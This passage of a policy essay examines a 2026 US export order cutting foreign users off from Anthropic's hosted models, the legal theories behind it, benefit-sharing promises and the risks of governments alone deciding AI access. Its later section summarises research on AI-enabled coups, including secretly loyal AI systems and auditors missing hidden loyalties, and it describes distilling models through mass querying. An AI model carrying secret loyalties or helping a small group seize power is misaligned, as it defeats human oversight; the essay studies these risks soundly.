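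Controlling the model's replies would come closer to addressing what worried officials in June. Suppose a foreign user asks for working code to break into a power company's network, and the model supplies it. Rozenshtein suggests that this reply might itself count as technology under the EAR, because it is information needed to develop or use tools that the EAR already control. It would also count as released, because the user can read it on his screen. But nearly all replies are harmless, and a harmless reply does not become controlled technology just because a foreign user asked for it.

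The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter named two models but did not name any particular outputs or controlled items that might come from them. A ban on replies the model has not yet written also looks like a ban on potential access, and BIS says potential access is not a release. Officials could use this theory to make a company block certain answers, but they could not justify switching off the whole model for foreigners unless its filters failed badly.

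The access theory, which treats using the model as the export, is the only one broad enough to cover the whole order. It also has the weakest legal basis. As Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the weights stay in the United States, and foreign users get access to a capability without possessing the technology.

BIS had told companies for years that this kind of service is not an export, in advisory opinions on cloud computing issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown found all three still on the BIS website in June 2026. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a company could host software on an American server for foreign users as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Fable's ordinary customers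 seem to meet these conditions, unless some of its replies are controlled technology. An agency can change its position, but a company that has relied on the same advice since 2009 has a fair complaint if it learns of the change from a private letter late on a Friday.

### Distillation, object code and published software

The department's best argument for the access theory is distillation, which means sending a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If a rival can rebuild much of a model from its answers, access does give away technology, though more slowly than handing over a copy of the model would.

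The Harvard essay replies by comparing AI models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. With enough work, an engineer can reconstruct source code from object code. Yet the EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, so a company can give a finished program to a foreign employee in Texas without making a deemed export. The essay argues that access to a model should likewise not count as a release just because someone could use it for distillation.

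This is a good argument for foreigners inside the United States. It is weaker for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country has long counted as an export. However, distillation takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks. A Canadian lawyer who asks forty questions a week will not collect enough answers to rebuild Fable 5. The risk of distillation supports limits on bulk use, and perhaps identity checks for heavy users, much better than it supports a ban on all foreigners.

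Anthropic might be able to use an exception for published software, which the Harvard essay describes as covering software that has spread widely. Fable 5 was on sale to hundreds of millions of people, but customers could only use it and didn't receive copies, so Anthropic would have to argue that serving a model disseminates it. That would be hard to reconcile with its stronger argument, that serving a model releases nothing. Mythos 5 would be unlikely to qualify anyway, because only a small group of organisations could use it. The exception suits open-weight models far better.

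The government could have tried a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury already uses it to ban some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of IEEPA against "informational materials", a term that arguably covers a model's replies, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. According to the Harvard essay, this route is legally even weaker than the one Lutnick took.

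### The power Congress has not yet granted

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, and issue licences and penalties for it. The immediate worry was that Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The bill had still not passed the Senate in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

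Critics of the June order argue that Congress would not bother to grant a power the department already had. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because a vote in one chamber does not change what a 2018 statute means, and legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt. The bureau's own behaviour is better evidence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

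*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November, requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of performance, the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. The law firm WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act authorises all of these requirements.

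Even so, the November rule is easier to defend than the June order. Advanced chips are undoubtedly controlled items, and somebody did ship them abroad, whereas nobody ships anything when a foreigner uses a hosted model. BIS also published the rule with an explanation and invited comments for 60 days. Although the rule took effect immediately, a data-centre operator in Malaysia can at least read it, work out whether it applies, and object.

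### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic's, tried to get a legal answer by suing the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. In its complaint, quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, the company said the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a small company could not recover from falling behind competitors that kept working.

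Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both ECRA and IEEPA, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. It asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to ask for a temporary block in the meantime. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop officials from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July, a week after Lutnick lifted the controls. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export, and the next company to lose access to a model this way will have to argue the question from the beginning.

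Anthropic had the most direct reason to challenge the order but was not a party to Legion's suit. It said publicly that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason to negotiate, and an order that lasts less than three weeks is hard to challenge in court, even for a company that wants to.

### Code, speech and the encryption dispute

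The United States has had a similar argument before. In the early 1990s, the government put strong encryption on the Munitions List, alongside weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it online. According to the news outlet SAN, he would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, or face civil and criminal penalties.

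Bernstein took the government to court, where a judge agreed with him that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. In November 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list, which had far fewer restrictions. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the limits on publishing were unconstitutional. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and regulators loosened the rules again before it could. The case ended on a technicality a few years later. *Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests because it never produced a final appellate judgment.

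Bernstein's position would help a researcher today who wanted to publish a paper and the code for training a model. It applies less well to the model's weights, because another programmer could read Bernstein's program and learn from it, while a file of weights is mainly useful for running the model. SAN reports that courts have protected code when its expressive value outweighs its function, and that Rozenshtein sees no reason to protect the distribution of weights automatically. This seems right for a company distributing a product. A scientist who releases a small model so that others can study how it works has a better claim, and a court might well treat the two differently.

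Hosted models are even further from the Bernstein case. Bernstein wanted to give his code away, while Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells the model's answers. A free-speech argument would have to rest on those answers, which are at least readable text. An American who lost access to Fable 5 could argue that the government had cut her off from information. Officials would reply that the order restricted only foreigners and targeted the model's hacking ability, not the opinions it might express. According to SAN, Legion made no First Amendment argument, but the Harvard essay reports that a litigant citing Legion's complaint raised the related point about informational materials.

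A company may have a stronger free-speech claim if officials are punishing it for something it said. Anthropic made this argument in a separate dispute, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin found that the company would probably prove retaliation and issued a preliminary injunction. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

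Not every court has agreed with Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided panel of another appeals court allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Neither case concerns export controls, but a judge willing to examine officials' motives in those cases could also ask why they singled out one developer in June, when other companies' models could do much the same things.

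### What a lawful order can leave out

If the Senate passed the Remote Access Security Act, Commerce would have much clearer power over hosted models, and much of the legal case against another order like June's would disappear. But the bill would not help meet the domestic claim. According to Crowell & Moring, it extends the bureau's existing powers to remote access. Officials could still use those powers through a private letter that gives no reasons.

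The end of the June controls is not reassuring either. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. The full terms of the commitments are also secret, so a customer cannot judge how likely another shutdown is.

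According to S&P Global, Kessler said at the July hearing that the industry now understood that BIS could restrict a model if its developer skipped the voluntary route. When Keith Self, a Republican, asked about the bureau's policies, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

He has a point about speed, since writing a rule takes months and attackers could exploit a serious flaw over a weekend. But BIS could send an emergency letter on Friday and give its reasons the following week. Mayer Brown suggests a more lasting remedy within existing law. Once officials know which technical abilities worry them, they could publish a threshold in the control list's existing holding category for new items. Every developer could then check its own models against that threshold. In June, Anthropic could at least negotiate with officials, while Legion learned that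 it had lost its main tool when the tool stopped working.

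## What does the promise that AI will benefit all of humanity require?

Even if Congress gave the Commerce Department clear power over hosted models and the courts supervised it well, a hospital in Kenya would have no say in whether it could use them. Yet AI companies have promised for years that the technology will benefit everyone. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Google DeepMind's mission is partly to "ensure AI benefits everyone", as quoted in a report on benefit sharing by Dennis and colleagues.

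This promise requires at least that some of the gains reach people in every country. It is harder to show that everyone must also have access to the most capable models, or a say in who gets them. The best argument for giving people a say is that without one, they depend on somebody else who can take the benefit away.

### The promise from 2014 to 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated an early version of this promise, which he called the common good principle, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, the principle is that superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) should be developed "only for the benefit of all of humanity", guided by moral ideals that many people share. This leaves open who would judge whether a project met the standard and what would happen if it didn't.

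Bostrom saw an advantage in starting to cooperate early, while nobody knew who would gain most. Similarly, a speaker quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, said people should establish the expectation that AI will benefit everyone "before anyone has a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it". That moment has largely passed, because two countries now control most of the computing power behind frontier systems and both governments can see what they would be giving up.

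The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference of AI researchers and others, contain three versions of the promise. AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", the prosperity it creates should be "shared broadly", and superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The last phrase rules out a government building superintelligence for its own country's good, but still allows a government to decide alone if it tries to act in everyone's interest.

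The principles also set no minimum share. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* objects that subsistence payments to people who lose their jobs might count as sharing, even while others gain enormous wealth. That is a fair criticism of "shared broadly", though it is hard to see how a subsistence payment would "empower" anyone.

In 2016 and 2017, OpenAI wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", according to Fortune's (2026) review of its filings. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised "broadly distributed benefits" instead. Benefits can be distributed broadly but unevenly, so the newer promise is easier to keep.

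In its Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which means it must put humanity's interests first, as a trustee does for a beneficiary. But the Charter leaves OpenAI to decide what "unduly" means and gives the rest of humanity no way to challenge that decision.

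In April 2026, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that key decisions about AI should come from "democratic processes" and should not be "just made by AI labs". He did not say whose democratic processes, and the American Congress and the Danish parliament could easily disagree about whether a Danish hospital should have a model. Altman also imagined periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which could include restricting who gets a dangerous model.

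On 8 June, four days before the order against Anthropic, Altman and Pachocki (2026) opposed power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals" in *Built for broad benefit* and hoped that many countries would "build, benefit, and hold power". Taken literally, this rules out sole control by one or two governments, even generous ones. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI accepted the White House's limits on GPT-5.6, and its public commitment to spreading power gave excluded customers no way to object.

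### Receiving gains, having access and having a say

These statements mix up three things a person might get from AI: a share of the gains, such as money or cheaper medicine; access to the models for her own use; and a say in decisions about distribution, directly or through a representative.

Dennis and colleagues, in their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three ways to share the benefits of AI. Companies and governments can share the resources for developing it, such as chips, data, skilled people and know-how. They can share access to finished systems through applications, APIs or open models. They can also share the financial proceeds, which are the most flexible because recipients can spend money on AI or on other needs, such as roads.

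Sharing resources can come close to giving a country a say, because a country with its own data centre and engineers needs permission from others less often. But the chips are of little use without the engineers. The report also suggests "Sharing Governance", a form of benefit sharing that would give poorer countries a part in international decisions about AI.

Many people who are allowed to use advanced AI can't afford it or get online. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access. Falling prices make subscriptions more affordable, but they don't help people without reliable internet. A company could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, although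 customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Companies also excluded some countries entirely. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in Belarus, China, North Korea, Iran, Russia and Syria.

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed in 2019. An AI company promises to give away a meaningful part of its profits if they pass a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. A trust or an international body could distribute the money. The company gives up little by signing while such profits look unlikely. If it does earn them, it will have a strong reason to look for a way out, so the promise is more credible if it is legally binding from the start.

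OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, under which investor returns above a high cap would go to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI reportedly planned to abandon this model to attract investors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, which means it must advance its stated mission as well as make money. Anthropic has the same legal form, which does not oblige it to redistribute profits above any threshold.

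Governments could instead tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or pay into a global fund. A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Its income would rise with the companies' profits, just when AI might be putting the most people out of work. Past aid gives some idea of how generous governments would be. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

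People can share in the gains from AI, have access to it, or have a say over it without having the other two. A farmer with no internet connection might get a yearly payment from a windfall fund, although she never uses AI and has no say over it. A translator in Manila might have excellent access to a model but end up poorer because her clients switch to it. Her government might have a seat on an international body, yet receive no money and be outvoted when the body decides to withhold the newest model from both the government and her.

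Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest three criteria for dividing up what superintelligence might bring.

- Universal benefit means that everyone exposed to the risks of creating it gets some share of the gains as compensation. They give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would bear her share of the danger.
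- Epsilon-magnanimity takes its name from the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity. If a tiny fraction of a vast fortune would meet people's basic needs, somebody should make sure that they get it.
- Continuity means keeping enough order and stability that wealth and power do not become needlessly concentrated or pass to new hands more or less at random.

Epsilon-magnanimity is the idea that a very rich state might make an enormous difference by giving away a tiny share of its income, such as 0.1 percent. Paying every person alive $40,000 a year would have cost about $300 trillion when the paper came out, several times world output. If the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings, the same payment would cost 5 percent of output. The worst outcome would be for the rich state to give nothing. Most countries that miss the 0.7 percent aid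 target still give something, so on this view their record is less discouraging than it looks.

Universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity are mainly about gains. Continuity comes closer to giving people a say, because it limits how much power anyone can gather. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of power over ten people's lives. They therefore favour guaranteeing everyone some control over their own circumstances, though this falls far short of a vote on who gets a frontier model. They also accept that a magnanimous future could come about either through many parties who each have some influence or through one extremely powerful party that happens to be generous.

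### Why people who benefit might need a say

Political philosophers have argued for decades about who should take part in a decision. One answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Robert Goodin, a political philosopher at the Australian National University, has defended a very broad version that would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. He thinks authority should follow people's dealings with one another, which no longer match state borders.

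Anthropic's foreign users have a strong case under this principle, since a decision in Washington stopped their work overnight. The foreign hospital that never got the model has a strong case too. If the principle is right, it supports the international claim. It may also support the plural claim, because some of the people affected, such as security researchers, have interests that no government represents well.

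In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin also gives a reason to expect resistance. People who already have the vote dislike extending it, because each new voter dilutes their own influence. Campaigners for the British Reform Act of 1832 hoped that middle-class men, once they had the vote, would help the poor to win it, but many of the new voters lost interest in reform.

The principle has some odd consequences. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, thought it was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he recalled a Latin American friend suggesting, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because those elections affected them so much. In Fung and Gray's summary of her objections, Anna Stilz argues that giving outsiders influence can damage a community's ability to govern itself according to its own priorities. She adds that a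 vote may not protect the people who most need protection, since a small minority can vote on everything and lose every time.

People can have influence without a vote, however. Fung and Gray also count as influence the right to speak in a public meeting and rules that make officials review how a decision affects outsiders. The Commerce Department could give foreign hospitals some influence over an export order by publishing an assessment of how the order would affect them and inviting them to comment.

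The main alternative is the all-subjected principle. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* defines it as giving a say to all and only the people subjected to a decision. Andrić (2020) distinguishes a version in which "subjected" means legally bound by the decision from one in which it means coerced by it.

The all-subjected principle supports the domestic claim much more readily than the international one. The June order legally bound Anthropic, and officials threatened it with penalties. A nurse in Denmark who lost a useful tool was affected by the order, but on the ordinary reading she was not subjected to it, because nobody in Washington ordered her to do anything. Anthropic's foreign staff in California have a better case, because they live under American law and cannot vote on it.

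That is convenient for governments, but the principle has its own difficulties. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) try to give the most credible account of being subject to the law, and find problems even with that. The difference between binding people and merely affecting them also looks small in this case, because the order named foreign nationals as the people who could not use the models. It seems odd to say that a rule excluding a group by name doesn't apply to that group because someone else has to enforce it.

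Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when they are dominated, meaning that somebody else has the power to interfere in their choices as he pleases, even if he never uses it. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may let her do whatever she likes for years, but she still has to watch his mood and keep him happy.

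On this account, a benefit that someone else can withdraw at will can leave the person who receives it unfree. Taking away a tool that a hospital depends on interferes with its choices, though refusing to provide the tool in the first place may not. Lutnick could change his list of permitted Mythos 5 users whenever he liked, so even a company on it had good reason not to annoy the Commerce Department.

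Dennis and colleagues describe how whole countries could end up in this position. A country might come to rely on foreign AI for its public services, and the supplying state could then threaten to withdraw it unless the country changes a policy. A state could also create new trade barriers and offer to relax them in return for concessions. They warn that if the supplier breaks its promise, the recipient may be worse off than if it had never accepted the help, because it will have planned around that help.

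This seems the best argument that a promise of benefit should also give people something like a say, because it holds even when the supplier is generous. But it does not necessarily require a vote. A treaty right to notice and an independent hearing would reduce the supplier's power, as would a second supplier of similar quality, since a hospital that can easily switch has less to fear. The argument also applies to companies. If a developer can drop a country's customers whenever it likes, those customers are dominated whether or not any official is involved.

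### Can a good trustee do the job?

People often benefit from decisions in which they have no vote. Parents decide for small children, and trustees manage pensions for workers they have never met. A government with sole control of advanced AI could likewise consult experts, give models to foreign hospitals and refuse them to foreign armies. Patients in those hospitals might be better off than if 190 governments had to agree first.

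The promise does not logically require a vote, so this reply works up to a point. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the reply could become stronger. They give three grounds for political participation: it brings in information, it ensures that different interests count, and it may be valuable in itself. A superintelligent system might gather the information better than voters do and work out what people want without asking them. That would leave only the third ground, which people might even come to find quaint. The paper presents this as a possibility, and it would be rash to design institutions around an ability that nobody has yet shown a machine to have.

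For now, a distant trustee can easily miss what people living there would notice. Fung and Gray describe a case from philanthropy that Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich examine. The Gates Foundation gave about $100 million to fight AIDS in Botswana, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly. During the same period, infant mortality rose and deaths of mothers rose sharply. Some critics blame the programme's high salaries for drawing doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. It is hard to prove that this caused the deaths, but people in Botswana had little say in the foundation's decisions. Saunders-Hastings and Reich add that philanthropists should give beneficiaries a say even when the help does no harm, because leaving them out treats them as less than equals.

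Ordinary trustees also work under supervision. Pensioners, for example, can sue a trustee who spends their pension fund on himself. OpenAI has accepted some supervision of this kind. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, explains that under agreements connected with the company's restructuring, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when making decisions about safety and security. This is a real constraint, but one of the agreements is with the attorney general of Delaware, who is elected by the voters of a state of about a million people. A patient in Nairobi is also an intended beneficiary of the mission but has no obvious way to enforce it.

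A government is an even less natural trustee for the world, because it already has a duty to its own citizens.

### An illustrative calculation

The two duties can conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing a model gives foreigners 100 units of benefit but leaves the home country 20 units worse off, perhaps because its commercial lead shrinks and its risk of attack rises. The world as a whole gains 80 units.

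A government rarely counts a foreigner's gain as equal to a citizen's. Let *w* be the weight it gives to one unit of foreign benefit, from 0 (no concern) to 1 (equal concern). Suppose that sharing AI would give foreigners 100 units of benefit and that citizens would lose 20. The government shares only if 100*w* is greater than 20, or *w* > 0.2.

Now take a government with a weight of 0.1. It counts the foreigners' 100 units as 10, which is less than the loss of 20, so it refuses. The world misses a net gain of 80, even though the government is neither corrupt nor cruel, cares a little about foreigners, and serves its voters faithfully. The table shows what the same government does when the circumstances change.

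| Situation | Net gain abroad | Net cost at home | Decision when *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing without payment | 100 | 20 | Refuse |
| Sharing is very cheap | 100 | 1 | Share |
| Foreigners pay 30 | 70 | −10 | Share |
| Foreigners can pay only 5 | 95 | 15 | Refuse |
| A 30 percent chance that foreigners later do the same in return | 94 | −10 | Share |
| Sharing also prevents 25 units of harm at home | 100 | −5 | Share |

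The second row is a small example of epsilon-magnanimity. When a government would give up almost nothing by sharing, it needs to care only slightly about foreigners to do it. If it gave them exactly zero weight, it would refuse to give up even one unit for them.

Trade closes the gap when foreigners can pay. Any price between 20 and 100 leaves both sides better off, even if the government cares nothing for foreigners. If it gives their interests a weight of 0.1, it would accept a little over 11. A bank in Frankfurt can therefore expect to get most American models fairly quickly. A rural clinic may be unable to pay for the same model, even if it would gain just as much in health. The government can also ask for political concessions instead of money, which brings back Pettit's worry about dependence.

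Reciprocity gives a government reason to share AI with countries that can offer something later. In the table's fifth row, foreigners might one day share something equally valuable at the same cost. The United States needs Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to help enforce its chip controls, so it has reason to treat them well. Most poor countries have much less to bargain with. Also, a government that expects to lose the next election may not value a favour that would be returned in ten years.

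Sometimes sharing protects the country that shares. Dennis and colleagues mention that the United States gives space-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. Sharing defensive AI could work similarly. If a foreign hospital repairs its software, criminals have one fewer place to spread an attack from. But the same model may also help attackers. If the expected harm at home rises from 20 to 50, the government needs a weight above 0.5 to share without payment.

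OpenAI (2026) wrote in June that its policy priorities would help governments "better serve their constituents" while advancing its mission for all of humanity. Both are often possible, but serving constituents conflicts with benefiting humanity when the people who would gain are poor, have little to offer in return, and live in a country whose problems do not spread to others.

Giving foreigners votes would make their interests count for more, but it could create the opposite problem. If every unit counted equally, a world body would approve a plan that gave foreigners 100 units and took 99 from the home country. The home country's voters would have good reason to want a limit on what others could take from them. Giving companies a say might not help the clinic either, since a company has its own reasons to prefer customers who can pay.

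An outside payment might do more. When the clinic can pay only 5, the government in the example is 5.5 units short of agreeing. A windfall fund that contributed 6 would change the government's decision, and the world would gain 80.

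## Why might it be dangerous for governments alone to decide?

The government in that calculation turned the clinic away because it put its own citizens first. A government could also use its control over AI to stay in power, and then its own citizens would suffer too. This is the fear of power concentration, in which so few people hold economic, military or political power that others can no longer check them. There are also more ordinary dangers: officials may favour their friends, hide weak reasons, make a mistake that nobody else can correct, or keep a useful tool from someone who would have done something new with it.

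### The power concentration argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Access to frontier models is becoming a source of economic and military power.
2. Whoever grants that access can reward supporters and punish critics.
3. AI lets rulers do without many of the people whose cooperation they now need.
4. Courts, legislatures, journalists and rivals cannot check a ruler whose AI is much better than theirs.

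If all four are true, a government that alone decides who gets the best models could gather power that nobody else could check, and might never have to give it up.

Access to advanced AI already brings some power. An intelligence agency with a model like Mythos 5 can look for flaws in another country's systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by buying up rare minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value, filing huge numbers of patents, or helping write the rules its rivals must follow.

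How much a lead is worth depends on how fast AI improves. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage only if it arrived in a very rapid leap and undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If progress is more gradual, other states can roughly keep up. Recent evidence is mixed. Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models eight days after the general release of GPT-5.6, but was far behind them at hacking.

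The power to reward and punish is easier to see. Legion LegalTech feared for its survival within two weeks of the June order. Like the kind master in Pettit's example, officials who control the list of trusted partners don't have to threaten anyone openly. But the strength of the threat depends on how much better the restricted model is than the next best one. A slightly older model may do nearly as well at drafting contracts, but it may not at finding flaws in an operating system.

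### Ruling without other people

Rulers need many people to cooperate with them. In August 1991, hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but commanders were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. The report, from a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, describes three dangers. AI systems that replace soldiers and civil servants could be openly loyal to one leader, or secretly loyal to whoever trained them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking.

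Exclusive access matters most to the question of who gets AI, because it would be dangerous even if no army used robots. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow as rising training costs leave fewer organisations able to build frontier models. One of these organisations may pull far ahead once AI can do AI research, and governments might merge the remaining projects for security. They also expect managers within each project to withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public, and later from most employees. A chief executive could still demand full access in order to work faster, and a head of state could demand it for national security.

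A small group with such access could then have AI design autonomous weapons, with no human engineers to blow the whistle. It could hack the army's existing weapons, or use AI to plan a more traditional seizure of power, improve its propaganda, and search carefully for loopholes in the constitution. It might not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The report estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system by 2030, if each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain.

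If a model is too dangerous to release to the public, that is also a reason to give it to very few people, but the fewer people who have it, the less anyone else can do to stop them. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* applies this point to Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase early access to Mythos. A model that is good at hacking means fewer people are needed to disrupt important systems at a critical moment. Anthropic chose those partners, so the danger also exists when a company decides who gets access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise warns that AI companies could acquire intelligence and cyber abilities like those of states, without the democratic checks.

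Davidson and his co-authors say that all three dangers depend on AI far more advanced than anything available in April 2025, when they wrote. Models have improved a great deal since then, especially at hacking, but no army has replaced its soldiers with robots. Choosing which hospitals get a model also would not be nearly enough to stage a coup. The government would have to keep the best AI for itself and deny it to everyone who might resist. The 30-day preview in Executive Order 14409 gives officials only a short head start, though it would matter much more if AI research sped up so much that a month's delay left everyone else with a far weaker model.

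Courts and legislatures may need the same AI tools as the executive for some checks but not for others. An auditor with weak AI could easily miss a secret loyalty that a much stronger system had hidden, but a judge can still learn a lot from a minister's emails about whether he acted lawfully. A president may have some influence over the tools his overseers get. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to supply Claude to all three branches of government. Six months later, on the president's order, the agency suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. Congress and the courts could still buy AI elsewhere, which they could not do if the executive controlled every sale.

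Katzke and Futerman have a similar worry for a different reason. Many people who want the United States to be the first to build superintelligence say it would give the country a decisive advantage over every other military. If so, it would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over other Americans. Whoever controlled it might be one company, one project leader, or part of the national security establishment. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. A project in a race would also have to move quickly and in secret, with no time for public debate about how to limit their power.

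A government can have overwhelming power abroad without having the same power over its own citizens. American presidents have had sole authority to launch nuclear weapons for decades, but those weapons don't help a president arrest a senator or read a journalist's messages. AI could help with both, so the nuclear example is only partly reassuring.

### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson had earlier compared the effects of merging Western countries' efforts to build artificial general intelligence into one project with those of keeping several, looking at racing, power concentration and security, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

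A single Western project would have no Western rivals to race against. The benefit might be small, since regulation could also slow a race, and competition has some good effects, such as giving companies a reason to expose faults in one another's systems. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might give the United States a bigger lead and so more time for safety work. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a single American project might be slow and bureaucratic.

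If governments alone decided who gets advanced AI, power would become more concentrated. Fewer outside experts would be able to spot wrongdoing, and there would be less pressure to sell good AI cheaply to everyone else. A single project would also work more closely with the government, because a president can pay much closer attention to one project than to five.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on security, but it would be a more tempting target.

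Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging AI projects into one would probably be bad because it would concentrate power, but they call their work a rough research note and say the question is very unclear. They say they could be wrong if only a single project could be made secure enough, if regulators could not restrain a race between companies, if China would not speed up much, or if somebody could design a single project with checks that held. They have not seen a convincing design, and ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks. They also think that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

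Their subject is who builds AI, and only some of their reasoning applies to who may use it.

| Issue | Effect of merging the builders | Effect of sole government control over access |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less, though perhaps not much less | Little change, since the developers still compete |
| Racing with China | Could go either way | Little direct effect |
| Power concentration | More | More, though rival developers survive |
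| Theft of model weights | Harder, but more tempting | Little change, since the weights stay where they are |

Sole control over access therefore brings some of the harm that worries them and very few of the possible benefits. The harm is probably smaller too, because several companies still have their own engineers, their own models and good reason to complain. One of their suggestions would concentrate the building of AI without concentrating its use. A single project could do only the basic training and safety tests, and then have to share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt them and sell access. In the summer of 2026, the United States had something closer to the reverse, with several companies building frontier models and one government approving their first users.

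### Favouritism and the Pentagon dispute

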